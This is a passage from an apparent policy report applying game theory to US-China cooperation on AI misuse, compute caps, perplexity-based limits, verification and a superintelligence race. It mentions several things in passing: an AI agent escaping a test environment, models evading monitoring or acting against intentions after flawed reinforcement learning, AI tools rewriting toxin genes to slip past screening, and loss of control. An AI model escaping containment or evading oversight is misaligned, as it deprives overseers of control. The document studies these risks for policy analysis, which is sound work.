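| Weakest link, protection worth 5, cost 6 | −1 | −6 | 0 | 0 | Needs outside help |
| Weakest link, protection worth 1, cost 2 | −1 | −2 | 0 | 0 | Needs payment or pressure |
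| Efforts add up, each worth 3 to both, cost 4 | 2 | −1 | 3 | 0 | Prisoner's dilemma |

An agreement against "AI misuse" in general would cover problems from every row.

### States that shelter ransomware gangs

Ransomware is software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Many of the most damaging ransomware gangs have worked from Russia, and some of their programs check a computer's language settings and shut down if the language is Russian. In May 2021, a gang called DarkSide attacked Colonial Pipeline, which carries nearly half the fuel used on the American east coast. The company closed the pipeline for several days and paid about $4.4 million.

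President Joe Biden pressed Vladimir Putin about ransomware gangs in June 2021. The following January, Russia's security service arrested 14 alleged members of one gang, REvil, and said it had acted at Washington's request. Russia invaded Ukraine six weeks later and the cooperation ended. Russian courts convicted several of the men, and in 2025 released four of them for time already served.

The arrests suggest that Russia could act against the gangs when it had a reason to. Suppose the host country loses 1 from the gangs' activity, would lose 2 by policing them, and gains 3 from the damage they do to its rival. It then ends up with 2 if it tolerates the gangs and −2 if it suppresses them. The victim would have to offer or threaten something worth more than 4 to the host to change its mind. Better information would not help, because both sides already know where the gangs are. North Korea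 goes further than tolerating criminals. The FBI blamed North Korea's hackers for stealing about $1.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit in February 2025.

Countries hit by ransomware can make some progress without help from the countries that host the gangs. The United States started the Counter Ransomware Initiative in 2021 and left Russia out. Its members share information about attacks, and in 2023 most of them pledged that their government institutions would not pay ransoms. The pledge makes attacks on those institutions less profitable wherever the gang is based, but it does not bind private companies.

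### DNA made to order

Companies sell custom-made DNA to researchers. Careful suppliers compare each order with the genes of dangerous germs and check who the customer is. Members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, which say they account for about 80 percent of the market, do this voluntarily. A terrorist who wanted to build a virus would need only one supplier that did not screen orders. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology reported in 2024 that 36 of 38 suppliers had filled disguised orders for fragments of the 1918 influenza virus. The fragments were harmless by themselves, but the result implies that many suppliers could be deceived even if they screened orders.

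Governments face something close to the assurance game over screening DNA orders, since a pandemic would reach them all. But screening costs suppliers money and delays orders, so a company that skips it can undercut its competitors. A government that wants a biotechnology industry may side with its companies against screening rules. The United States tried to change suppliers' incentives in 2024 by telling federally funded researchers to buy only from those that screen. In May 2025, Trump ordered officials to revise the policy. A rule for buyers affects foreign suppliers that want American customers, but not those that sell only elsewhere.

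AI has made screening harder. In October 2025, a team led by Microsoft researchers reported in *Science* that AI protein-design tools could rewrite the genes for toxins so that screening software missed many of them. The team and the software's makers developed a correction before publication, and the improved programs caught about 97 percent of the toxin versions most likely to work. Such corrections are easy to share because every supplier that screens wants them, but getting every supplier to install them requires enforcement.

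### Open-weight models

Once a developer releases a model's weights, anyone can remove its safeguards and run it privately, and the developer cannot take it back. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) calls the security of such models an unsolved technical problem. It also explains why neither government is eager to restrict open models. China's open models help it build its technology into other countries' systems, and Beijing would see American pressure to restrict them as an attempt to make China less competitive. Washington's AI plan of July 2025 praised open models for their "geostrategic value".

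Suppose each of two states gains 5 from openly releasing its best model, but one dangerous open model anywhere would do 8 in harm to each of them through terrorism and crime. A second such model would add little harm, because attackers need only one. If neither state releases, both get 0. A state that releases gets −3 whatever the other does, and a state that holds back while the other releases gets −8. Each state therefore does better to hold back if the other does and to release if the other releases, which makes this another assurance game.

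If the expected harm is 3 instead of 8, releasing is worth 2 whatever the other state does. Both states release, and both are better off than if neither had. Countries with no model to export lose 3 each. The two governments may also expect different losses. If China expected to lose 3 and the United States 8, China would release its model, and the United States could not prevent the harm by withholding its own.

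Much therefore depends on how dangerous open models are, and experts disagree. Open models also help defenders. Hugging Face, for example, used a Chinese one against the escaped OpenAI agent. Many governments also suspect the motives behind proposed restrictions. Pakistan's foreign minister told the Security Council that safety measures must not become "instruments of denial of technology", according to Roytburg. *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* quotes Cai Cuihong, a scholar at Fudan University, who warned against using AI security as an all-purpose reason to restrict open models. A rule that applied only to models that give substantial help with biological weapons would cost exporters much less than a general limit, since few customers want that ability.

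### A resolution without penalties

The UN Security Council dealt with an older version of this problem in April 2004. Two months earlier, the Pakistani scientist Abdul Qadeer Khan had confessed to selling nuclear technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea through a network of private firms. Resolution 1540, which the council passed unanimously, requires every UN member to ban non-state groups from acquiring nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and to control the materials and exports that could help them. China insisted on removing language about intercepting ships. Pakistan, then a member of the council, voted in favour but said it would not accept inspections.

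A committee collects national reports and matches countries that need help with countries that offer it. It cannot inspect or punish anyone. More than 180 states have sent at least one report, a high figure for a duty without penalties. Pakistan passed an export control law within months. Malaysia, where a factory had made centrifuge parts for Khan's network, did not pass one until 2010, after years of American pressure and just before a nuclear security summit in Washington.

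It is hard to know how many attacks the resolution has prevented, and a law may have little effect if port officials do not enforce it. The resolution also could not restrain a group that governed its own territory, such as Islamic State, which made mustard gas and used it in Syria in 2015. Even so, the record fits the weakest-link table fairly well. Most states were willing to accept the duty, and the gaps were mainly in states that lacked money and expertise or did not consider the matter urgent.

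### Money-laundering blacklists

Few governments defend money laundering in public, but a small country can earn a good deal by not checking where deposits come from. The Financial Action Task Force, which the G7 group of rich countries set up in 1989, therefore backed governments' stated common aversion to laundering with penalties. In June 2000 it named 15 countries and territories as uncooperative, among them Russia, Israel and Liechtenstein. It later added eight more, and by October 2006 it had removed all 23 after they changed their laws.

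The task force cannot fine anyone. Its lists work because foreign banks see dealings with listed countries as risky and make them slower and more expensive. In an International Monetary Fund working paper, Kida and Paetzold (2021) estimated that the milder "grey list" reduces a country's foreign capital inflows by an average of 7.6 percent of GDP. Morse (2019) found that listed countries criminalized terrorist financing sooner than unlisted ones.

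Pakistan was on the grey list from 2018 to 2022. In February 2020, one of its courts convicted Hafiz Saeed of financing terrorism. Saeed had founded Lashkar-e-Taiba, the group that India and the United States blame for the 2008 attacks in Mumbai, and Pakistan had detained and released him several times. Pakistan had tolerated a group that mainly attacked its rival India, much as Russia tolerated ransomware gangs, but the threat to its finances seems to have persuaded it to act.

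The blacklists have been better at changing laws than results. The task force reported in 2022 that 76 percent of the countries it had assessed had satisfactory laws, up from 36 percent in 2012, but that few were effective at getting banks and other businesses to prevent laundering. Some governments have used the rules against charities that criticise them. Powerful countries are hard to blacklist. The task force suspended Russia's membership in 2023 but did not blacklist it over the next two years, although Ukraine repeatedly asked it to. A blacklist for AI misuse would probably work best on small countries that host careless DNA suppliers, and worst on the two countries that produce most of the powerful models.

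### What Washington and Beijing have said

When Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, in October 2025, the Chinese account listed AI among promising subjects for cooperation, alongside telecom fraud and money laundering. After the Beijing summit in May 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the two countries would set up a protocol to keep "non-state bad actors" from exploiting the strongest models (Lawder, 2026, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*). China's foreign ministry confirmed only that the governments would hold a dialogue, and gave no details of its scope.

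Chinese scholars described the danger much as Bessent did. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University, quoted in *China-US launch AI dialogue*, warned that non-state groups were gaining new means of cyber and biological attack. She thought a sweeping agreement was unrealistic and preferred narrow exchanges, such as on how to evaluate models. Cai was willing to exchange methods for testing models and detecting fakes, but said China would not accept a framework that the United States had defined alone.

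*China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (Global Times, 2026) reports that the two governments held their first AI dialogue in September, as part of their trade talks. A few days later, Xi told Trump that their countries could "jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI", according to the Chinese account quoted in *‘Always under human control’* (Stan, 2026). The phrase does not mention terrorists or criminals, and could equally apply to governments' use of AI. Hours before the meeting, Trump had posted that he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is" and that the Department of Justice was its guardrail. The announced terms of the dialogue and the incident channel did not mention non-state groups either.

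The leaders' next meeting, in Shenzhen in November, led to an understanding about governments' own weapons. Bessent said both presidents wanted humans involved in any major military action, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). In the same interview, he said attackers were using "dangerous" Chinese models in cyberattacks, and the best defence was for American laboratories to keep their lead. The US Commerce Department had tightened China's access to advanced chips that week. By early December, neither government had announced the protocol Bessent had described in May, or any other joint measure against misuse by non-state groups.

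MacCarthy and Schonander do not think the two governments should negotiate such a measure yet. They would have experts regularly exchange what they know about testing models and reducing specific risks, including cyberattacks and help with biological weapons. Neither side would make its own precautions depend on the other's. MacCarthy and Schonander cite Biden and Xi's 2024 statement that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, a position each country had reasons to support anyway.

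This approach suits precautions that are worth taking even if other states don't take them, such as a state checking a model for flaws that would endanger its own hospitals. It is less suited to weakest-link problems, where a state's precautions may be wasted unless the other state takes them too. In those cases, the experts would also need to show each other that their controls work.

MacCarthy and Schonander would also keep Chinese access to the most powerful American models off the agenda, because such access is politically impossible in Washington. Anthropic's Claude Mythos found previously unknown flaws in software, and by July 2026 the company had shared it with 150 organisations in 15 countries so that they could protect their systems. None of the organisations was Chinese. Anthropic had reason to be careful, since attackers can also use such a model to find flaws. But the United States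 is also at risk when Chinese computers are poorly protected, because criminals can use them to attack American ones.

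## Limits on training and computing power

A limit on how powerful a model companies may train is harder for a state to accept than a rule that DNA suppliers must screen their orders. Screening also protects the state's own people, but a state that obeys a training limit gives up economic and military advantages that a rival can gain by disobeying. For example, if the United States and China agreed to cap the compute that any developer on their territory may use to train a model, either country could gain an advantage by breaking the agreement while the other kept it.

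| | State B keeps to the cap | State B exceeds it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| State A keeps to the cap | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| State A exceeds it | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

This is the prisoner's dilemma again. Each state does better by exceeding the cap whatever the other does, and it gets its highest payoff (5) if the other complies. Both therefore exceed the cap and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by complying.

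### The cost of noticing late

The two governments would face this choice repeatedly, so each can threaten to abandon the cap if the other exceeds it. Suppose a breach ends the deal for good, after which both states get 1 in every period. Let d be the weight a state gives to the next period's payoff compared with this one's. Keeping the deal forever is worth 3/(1 − d). Cheating is worth 5 now and 1 in every later period, or 5 + d/(1 − d). Keeping the deal is worth at least as much as cheating when d is 0.5 or more. In general, d must be at least (T − R)/(T − P), where T is the payoff from cheating alone, R from mutual restraint and P from mutual breach.

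This calculation assumes the victim notices after one period. If cheating goes undetected for k periods, the cheater receives 5 in each of them, and the weight must be at least 0.5 to the power 1/k.

| Periods before others notice | Weight needed if cheating alone pays 5 | Weight needed if it pays 9 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.87 |
| 4 | 0.84 | 0.93 |
| 8 | 0.92 | 0.96 |

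In the middle column, a state keeps the deal if it values payoffs at the time its cheating would be discovered at least half as much as payoffs today. This condition seems easy to meet. A government that values each year's payoffs at nine-tenths of the previous year's would keep the deal even if cheating took six and a half years to discover.

But the weight on next year must also reflect the chance that the deal will not last. Suppose there is a 40 percent chance each year that the cap becomes obsolete, perhaps because a third country builds a stronger model. The weight then falls from 0.9 to 0.54 (0.9 × 0.6), and the deal survives only if the other parties would notice cheating within about 13 months.

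That is a long time at the current pace of AI progress. METR, an American non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures the length of tasks that models can complete half the time, based on how many hours a skilled person would need. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that this length is doubling about every 3.6 months. At this rate, it grows about threefold in six months and tenfold in a year. A developer working in secret with fewer chips would probably progress more slowly, but a rival that kept to the cap might hardly progress at all.

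Retaliation might then come too late. If the cheater keeps its lead after exposure and goes on getting 4 instead of 1, it does better in every period than the 3 it would get from restraint, so it will not comply however much it values future payoffs.

The temptation to cheat may also grow while the deal holds. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) point out in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* that developers under a cap would keep discovering better training methods without using them. A company that broke the rules could then apply them all at once and quickly catch up to where it would have been without the cap. If this raised the payoff for being the only one to cheat from 5 to 9, the minimum weight on future payoffs needed to sustain the cap would rise from 0.5 to 0.75, so the cap could fail even if neither government became less patient.

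### Defining a breach

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California research group that wants to stop the development of superintelligence, published a draft agreement in November 2025. Under it, the United States and China would lead a coalition that bans training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations. A training run is one continuous process of training a model, and an operation is a single arithmetic step. The draft would also cap further training of an existing model at 10²³ operations.

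A high cap on training compute might restrain nobody. California's SB 53 uses 10²⁶ operations to define a frontier model. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology publication, quotes Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, as saying that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than that, in many cases far less. Some of those models advanced the frontier. If governments had capped training runs at 10²⁶ operations in January 2026, Anthropic could still have trained them legally.

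A fixed compute cap also becomes less restrictive as training methods improve. If the compute needed to reach a given ability fell by two-thirds each year, a cap of 10²⁴ operations would in two years allow models as capable as those that take 9 × 10²⁴ today. MIRI's draft therefore also bans research into better training methods. This closes the gap that worries Larsen and colleagues, but breaches of the ban would be much harder to detect than breaches of the cap, because a few researchers can work on a new method with far less equipment than a large training run needs.

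Another option is to cap the total compute that a company uses to improve its models. The company would then have an incentive to classify as much of its work as possible as something else. In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) want a definition that experts can apply without much disagreement, and that still slows progress when companies relabel their work to get around it. They would rather count some harmless work than miss some that speeds up AI. Counting everything a company does would be simplest, but it would prevent extra safety research, so they accept a more complicated rule.

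### Perplexity as a speed limit

A limit on a model's ability would cover gains from better methods as well as from more chips. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 22 November 2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, proposes basing such limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. If a model gives the correct next piece of text a probability of one quarter on average, its perplexity is 4. Better models have lower perplexity, so developers would agree not to go below a set value.

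Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, took up the idea on 30 November in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, sets out their two principles. Developers would agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and could loosen them as safety methods improved. Before passing each limit, a developer would have to show adequate safeguards. Altman and Brockman did not propose a first limit, an inspector or a penalty. Downes (2026), in a short commentary also titled *People must remain in control of the future*, thought the proposal amounted to having no limits. That seems too harsh, since a limit that will be loosened later can still constrain developers now. But each change would reopen the bargaining, and a developer that was ready to go further would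 have reason to exaggerate its safeguards.

Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He welcomed the idea of shared measures and published Anthropic's own figures, but saw three drawbacks in a limit based on this particular measure. Kaplan and Pachocki both want developers to hold back, but they disagree about what should count as failing to do so.

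Developers measure perplexity after pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text. They then use reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good answers to problems in fields such as science and programming. Kaplan's first objection is that perplexity doesn't measure what this second stage adds. 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026), a Chinese report on his article, gives the figures he used, which combine OpenAI's perplexity data with Anthropic's index of overall ability.

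| OpenAI model | Pretraining result | Score on Anthropic's index |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | Almost the same as o1 | 127 |
| o1 | Almost the same as GPT-4o | 142.5 |
| GPT-4.5 | Better than o3 | 137 |
| o3 | Worse than GPT-4.5 | 149 |

A limit set between the last two models would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which was more capable.

His second objection is that a developer can make a model's perplexity look worse without weakening the model. Suppose a model with a perplexity of 4 learns to give a probability of one in a million to one piece of text in every fifty, perhaps a rare spelling that it could do without. Its perplexity rises to about 5.1, although the model is nearly as useful as before. Larsen and colleagues give a more extreme case, a model that never writes the letter Z. Its perplexity is infinite because it gives zero probability to something that does occur. Auditors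 would spot that trick, but they would find it harder to judge a developer that had changed how its model divides text into pieces and could give a technical reason for doing so.

Kaplan also expects a limit on pretraining to push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to produce models that act against people's intentions. Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement learning exercises and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, highlights Kaplan's further point that companies could spend the waiting time finding better ways to train.

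Kaplan would also track a model's overall ability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. He would combine these measures with a proposal by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that companies wait before using a new model to develop stronger ones. These additions would close some gaps in the definition but make breaches harder to detect. A company that used its newest model for research during the waiting period would leave evidence only in its own records.

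Perplexity still has an advantage over compute. Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) quotes a METR employee who prefers perplexity because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using compute more efficiently. Mowshowitz thinks the measure is useful, but says companies' scores are hard to compare because their data and methods differ. OpenAI, for example, measured its models on its own code. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could easily make a common test text. As with other safety tests, agreeing on the text would be a coordination problem, and reporting scores honestly would be a collaboration problem.

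The limits would also need frequent revision. In the METR analysis *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculate that the logarithm of perplexity for OpenAI's models fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. A limit set 0.15 below the current models' log perplexity would have lasted about seven years at the old pace, but developers would reach it in about a year at the new pace, leaving little time to negotiate the next limit.

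### Seeing a breach

Larger training runs are easier for outsiders to detect. The H100, an AI chip that the American company Nvidia introduced in 2022, performs at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and perhaps 40 percent of that in practice. A run of 10²⁶ operations would therefore keep 100,000 of these chips busy for about a month. With cooling, they would draw around 140 megawatts, more power than 100,000 American homes use. Outsiders can find a building like that in satellite images or through the electricity company's planning applications.

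A run of 10²⁴ operations, the most that MIRI's draft allows, needs only 1,000 chips for a month. They would draw about 1.4 megawatts and could go unnoticed in an ordinary data centre. Satellites are therefore less useful for enforcing stricter caps, so the draft requires members to track the chips themselves and to move any group more powerful than 16 H100s into facilities that inspectors monitor. Smaller groups pose little danger, since 16 H100s would need about five years to reach 10²⁴ operations. New chips are easier to track because few factories make the most advanced ones. Finding chips that companies have already bought, or that smugglers have moved, would be much harder.

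Satellites cannot verify compliance with a limit on perplexity. Larsen and colleagues propose that auditors read a company's training code and data, and perhaps train the model further to reveal any abilities the company has hidden. The auditors would then see the information that competitors most want.

METR ran into this difficulty when it assessed how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. METR could publish its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers (*Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026). Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes a plan to place evaluators from several outside organisations within the company, with access comparable to that of its own risk assessors.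 They would monitor, among other things, how the company divides its compute between uses.

Governments could use the same arrangement, letting inspectors see everything but report only whether a developer had complied. This would protect secrets, but the other government would have to take the verdict on trust. Beijing is unlikely to accept the word of American evaluators who cannot show their evidence, and Washington would feel the same about Chinese ones. Each would want its own people on the inspection team, and would then worry, as Khrushchev did, that the other side's inspectors were spying.

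Even good monitoring can be slow to detect violations. The 1987 Montreal Protocol restricts CFCs, chemicals used in refrigerators and insulating foam that destroy the ozone layer, and scientists measure their concentration in the air around the world. Emissions of one of them, CFC-11, began to rise after 2012. Researchers reported this in 2018, and a year later others traced much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese government cracked down and emissions fell, so the agreement survived a delay of about six years. A few years of illegal CFC-11 use in foam gave China no lasting advantage over other members, but six years of undetected AI training might give a country one.

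### Making the penalty believable

The simplest penalty is to end the deal and resume the race, but this also hurts the state that imposes it. In the table, the victim of a breach gets 1 per period by racing but could get 3 by forgiving the cheater and returning to the deal. The cheater knows this and may expect forgiveness.

A better rule would make the cheater keep to the cap for one period while the victim exceeds it. The victim gets 5 in that period, so it gains from enforcing the penalty. The cheater gains 2 by cheating (5 instead of 3) and loses 3 in the next period (0 instead of 3), so cheating brings no net gain if the weight on the next period is at least two-thirds. This threshold is higher than 0.5, but the threat is easier to believe. For AI, the state that cheated might have to halt its largest training runs until the other state had trained a comparable model. The penalty would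 work only if inspectors could confirm the halt and the cheater had not already gained a lead that let it ignore the inspectors.

MIRI's draft goes much further by letting members respond to a dangerous breach with measures ranging from trade restrictions to disabling or destroying the offender's chips. That threat might be believable against a small country, but carrying it out against the United States or China would risk a war between nuclear powers. Either government might reasonably doubt that the other would do so over a disputed training run.

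### Making it pay to join

The economist Scott Barrett argued in *Coordination vs. voluntarism and enforcement in sustaining international environmental cooperation* (2016) that treaties work better when they change states' incentives, so that each wants to join once enough others have, than when they urge restraint or threaten to punish cheats. His main example is the Montreal Protocol, which barred members from trading CFCs, and later some products containing them, with countries that had not joined.

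Suppose 20 countries each gain 0.5 from trading with each of the others. Joining a treaty costs a country 4, and members may trade only with each other. The example leaves out the treaty's environmental benefits, since a country enjoys them whether or not it joins.

| Other countries that have joined | Payoff from joining | Payoff from staying out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | −4 | 9.5 |
| 13 | 2.5 | 3 |
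| 14 | 3 | 2.5 |
| 19 | 5.5 | 0 |

Once 14 other countries have joined, a country does better by joining too. There are two equilibria, one in which every country joins and one in which none does, so the treaty has turned a collaboration problem into a coordination problem. The main difficulty is then getting the first 14 to join. The Montreal Protocol took effect only when at least 11 states that together used two-thirds of the world's CFCs had ratified it, so no country had to cut off its trade under a treaty that hardly any others had joined. Every member of the UN had ratified it by 2009.

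Countries had reasons to join the Montreal Protocol besides its trade restrictions. From the early 1990s, rich countries paid much of poorer countries' compliance costs. Chemical companies had found substitutes for CFCs, and the United States expected to gain so much from preventing skin cancer that it had reason to act whatever other countries did. This makes it hard to tell how many countries joined because of the trade rules.

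Access to advanced chips could give countries a reason to join an AI treaty. Only ASML, a Dutch company, makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures most of those chips. If the suppliers' governments allowed sales only to treaty members, a country such as Brazil or Saudi Arabia would have to choose between joining and doing without the chips. Customs officers and chip companies could enforce the restriction more easily than inspectors could search every data centre in the world.

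The trade rule would work much less well on the United States and China, the two countries that matter most. The United States already limits China's access to the best chips, and China is building its own industry in response, so it would lose little by staying out. Washington could offer to lift the restrictions if China joined, but China could use the same chips to exceed the cap. Similarly, Canada supplied India with a research reactor for peaceful purposes, and India used plutonium from it in its first nuclear explosion, in 1974. Suppliers could limit chip sales to monitored facilities, but that would require the inspections that the trade rule was meant to replace.

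No one is in a good position to withhold chips from the United States. Taiwan, Japan and the Netherlands could in principle do it together, but all three depend on American protection, and the chipmaking machines built by the Dutch company ASML contain American parts. Access to chips could help bring other countries into a deal that Washington and Beijing had already made, which would reduce the chance of a third country overtaking them. The two governments would still have to monitor each other.

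### Could a cap hold without much enforcement?

Chayes and Chayes would expect governments that had chosen to negotiate a cap to mostly keep to it, whatever the penalties. There is also some evidence that a developer may stop without any agreement. Constantin reports that OpenAI says it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026, after an AI agent escaped from a test environment, and that the pause had "a real competitive cost". But the pause was short and followed an alarming accident, and OpenAI cites it as a reason for common rules that would keep cautious companies from falling behind.

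The Biological Weapons Convention is a harder test, because it bans a whole class of weapons and has no inspectors. The United States had given up its biological weapons in 1969, three years before the treaty opened for signature, and does not seem to have resumed making them. The Soviet Union signed and then cheated for about two decades, secretly expanding a programme that employed tens of thousands of people. President Yeltsin admitted this only in 1992. Many Soviet officials apparently believed that the Americans were cheating too, and inspections might have reassured them. The United States thus seems to have complied without enforcement, but a cap on AI would fail if either of the two main parties cheated.

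A government might also not want to exceed the cap, even in secret, because it fears that it could not control what it built. In that case cheating alone would be worth less than 3, and the two states would need reassurance more than penalties. It is hard to know how many governments have this fear, and a state has to plan for a rival that does not share it.

The case for light enforcement is strongest for a cap so high that only an enormous data centre could break it. Each side could then watch the other by satellite, as the United States and the Soviet Union did with missile launchers. Yet a cap that high may restrain nobody, and good compliance with it would then be uninformative, as Downs and his colleagues would expect. The cap would also become harder to monitor as training became more efficient. If the compute needed to train an equally capable model fell by two-thirds each year, a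 model that takes 100,000 chips today would take 1,000 in a little over four years.

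## Uncontrollable superintelligence

A state that secretly broke a training cap would do so to get ahead. It would have less reason to cheat if the result might be a superintelligence that nobody could control, since that could ruin the cheater too. No government wants that outcome, so a ban looks like a traffic rule that drivers follow because a crash would hurt them too.

However, parties can all fear an outcome and still bring it about. Stein's herders all fear the ruin of their pasture, but they overgraze it because each would rather share in the ruin than hold back alone. With superintelligence, the question is likewise whether a state whose rival is already building it would rather join a race that could end in disaster or stay out and let the rival build alone.

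People have answered similar questions both ways. Physicists working on the atomic bomb considered whether the first test might set fire to the atmosphere, and one of them, Arthur Compton, said it would be better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk ending mankind (quoted in Katzke and Futerman 2024, *The Manhattan Trap*). The Cold War slogan "better dead than Red" expressed the opposite preference. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang have warned that officials who think like this might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI to avoid falling behind (cited in Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung 2026, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*).

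Even a government that agreed with Compton might join the race. Staying out would not make it safe, because an AI system that escaped a rival's control would threaten it too. Joining adds some danger but also a chance of winning, so the government's choice depends on how the two compare.

### Four games from one set of payoffs

The numbers in this example are invented for illustration. Suppose a state gains 10 if it wins the race safely and 0 if its rival does. If neither state builds superintelligence, each gains 5. If either loses control, each loses 100. The probability of losing control is p if only one state builds and q if both do, where q is higher than p because they hurry. If both build and keep control, each is equally likely to win.

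When p is 3 percent, a state that builds alone has a 97 percent chance of getting 10 and a 3 percent chance of losing 100, so it expects 9.7 − 3 = 6.7. Its rival, which does not build, expects 0 − 3 = −3. If both build and q is 6 percent, each expects 0.94 × 5 − 6 = −1.3.

| p | q | Both refrain | State builds alone | State refrains alone | Both build | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
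| 3% | 6% | 5 | 6.7 | −3 | −1.3 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 3% | 10% | 5 | 6.7 | −3 | −5.5 | Chicken |
| 10% | 12% | 5 | −1 | −10 | −7.6 | Assurance game |
| 10% | 15% | 5 | −1 | −10 | −10.75 | Restraint is dominant |

Both states fear catastrophe equally in every row, but the four games call for different institutions. In the prisoner's dilemma, each state builds regardless of what the other does, so a ban needs monitoring and penalties. In chicken, each state hopes to be the only builder but would refrain if it were sure the other would build. Stein classed chicken as a dilemma of common aversions, but a ban would still need enforcement, because a state whose rival refrained could raise its payoff from 5 to 6.7 by building. In the assurance game, neither state wants to build unless the other does, so they mainly need evidence of each other's restraint. In the last row, each state refrains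 even if its rival builds, so they need no agreement.

Two comparisons determine which game the states are in. If its rival shows restraint, a state is better off building only if 10 − 110p is more than 5, which requires p to be below 5/110, or about 4.5 percent. If its rival is already building, a state is better off joining only if doing so adds less than four or five percentage points to the risk of catastrophe, which is roughly the point at which the extra danger cancels out the benefit of a half chance of winning.

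How much risk a second builder adds depends on whether the slower project is also completed. If both projects were completed and each had an independent 10 percent chance of going wrong, the chance that at least one went wrong would be 19 percent (1 − 0.9²), and each state would do better to refrain. If the first superintelligence ended the race, perhaps by stopping its competitors, a second builder would add only the risk that comes from haste, and the states would be in an assurance game or a prisoner's dilemma.

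The first comparison, between mutual restraint and building alone, does not include the payoff from a rival's win. Fear of losing the race therefore cannot turn an assurance game into a prisoner's dilemma, though it can make trust much harder to achieve. In the row where p is 10 percent and q is 12 percent, a state should refrain if it thinks its rival is at least 29 percent likely to refrain. If the state considers a rival's win as bad as catastrophe, and so values it at −100 instead of 0, that threshold rises to 89 percent. Building alone is still worth −1, less than the 5 from mutual restraint, so the game remains an assurance game, but the state would probably want inspectors to verify its rival's restraint.

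### Why the published models disagree

Katzke and Futerman conclude that a race to superintelligence is an assurance game. They start from two assumptions that advocates of racing make, and argue that these count against a race. One is that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, even over nuclear powers. The other is that governments understand this and care above all about survival.

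If both are true, a state that sees its rival nearing superintelligence has reason to attack before the rival succeeds. An AI system able to defeat a superpower's armed forces could also overpower its makers if it escaped their control. To outpace every competitor, it would have to improve very quickly, leaving little time to work out how to control it. Whoever commanded it could also seize power at home, so a democracy might win the race but lose its own system of government. Katzke and Futerman argue that the danger grows with the military advantage, so a government that expects an enormous advantage cannot easily consider the risk trivial. They take no position on how likely loss of control is.

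Katzke and Futerman's table gives each state 10 if both cooperate, 2 if it alone defects, 1 if both defect and 0 if it alone cooperates. If these numbers measure how much each outcome is worth, and don't only rank the outcomes, a state should cooperate when it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that the other will. This supports their claim that verification could be far from perfect, and that a treaty would need little enforcement. But they also assume that governments see being at an adversary's mercy as the worst possible outcome, and the table makes it only slightly worse than a mutual race, so it understates what a state would lose by trusting wrongly. The earlier example, which used an assumption closer to theirs, required 89 percent confidence that the other state would cooperate.

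A government that fears catastrophe could still choose to build superintelligence. Suppose Washington thinks it has a 10 percent chance of losing control if it builds. If it holds back, it sees a 20 percent chance that China will build, and it regards China's success and China's loss of control as equally bad. Building then halves the chance of the worst outcome. If inspections cut the chance of a Chinese project to 5 percent, holding back would become the safer choice.

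In the RAND report *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) derive two results from one model of a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can replace human thinking in most or all economic and military tasks. In the model, each of two countries either develops AGI at a baseline pace or accelerates by cutting back on safety. One of them is certain to develop AGI first, and if either accelerates, both suffer the same extra loss.

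Suppose being first is worth 10, being second is worth 0, and a country that keeps to the baseline while the other accelerates has a 20 percent chance of being first. Accelerating alone then raises a country's chance from 50 to 80 percent, a gain worth 3. If the shared cost is below 3, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. If it is above 3, they are in what Abraham and colleagues call a coordination game, which is an assurance game as this report uses the term.

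The model allows few other results, because the shared danger is the same whether one country accelerates or both do. A country whose rival accelerates will face that danger anyway, so it always does better to accelerate too, however great the danger. Abraham and colleagues find that the game could be chicken only if, among other conditions, the slower country were more likely to come first, which they consider unrealistic. They acknowledge that the game would change if a second accelerating country added to the danger, as it does in the four-game example.

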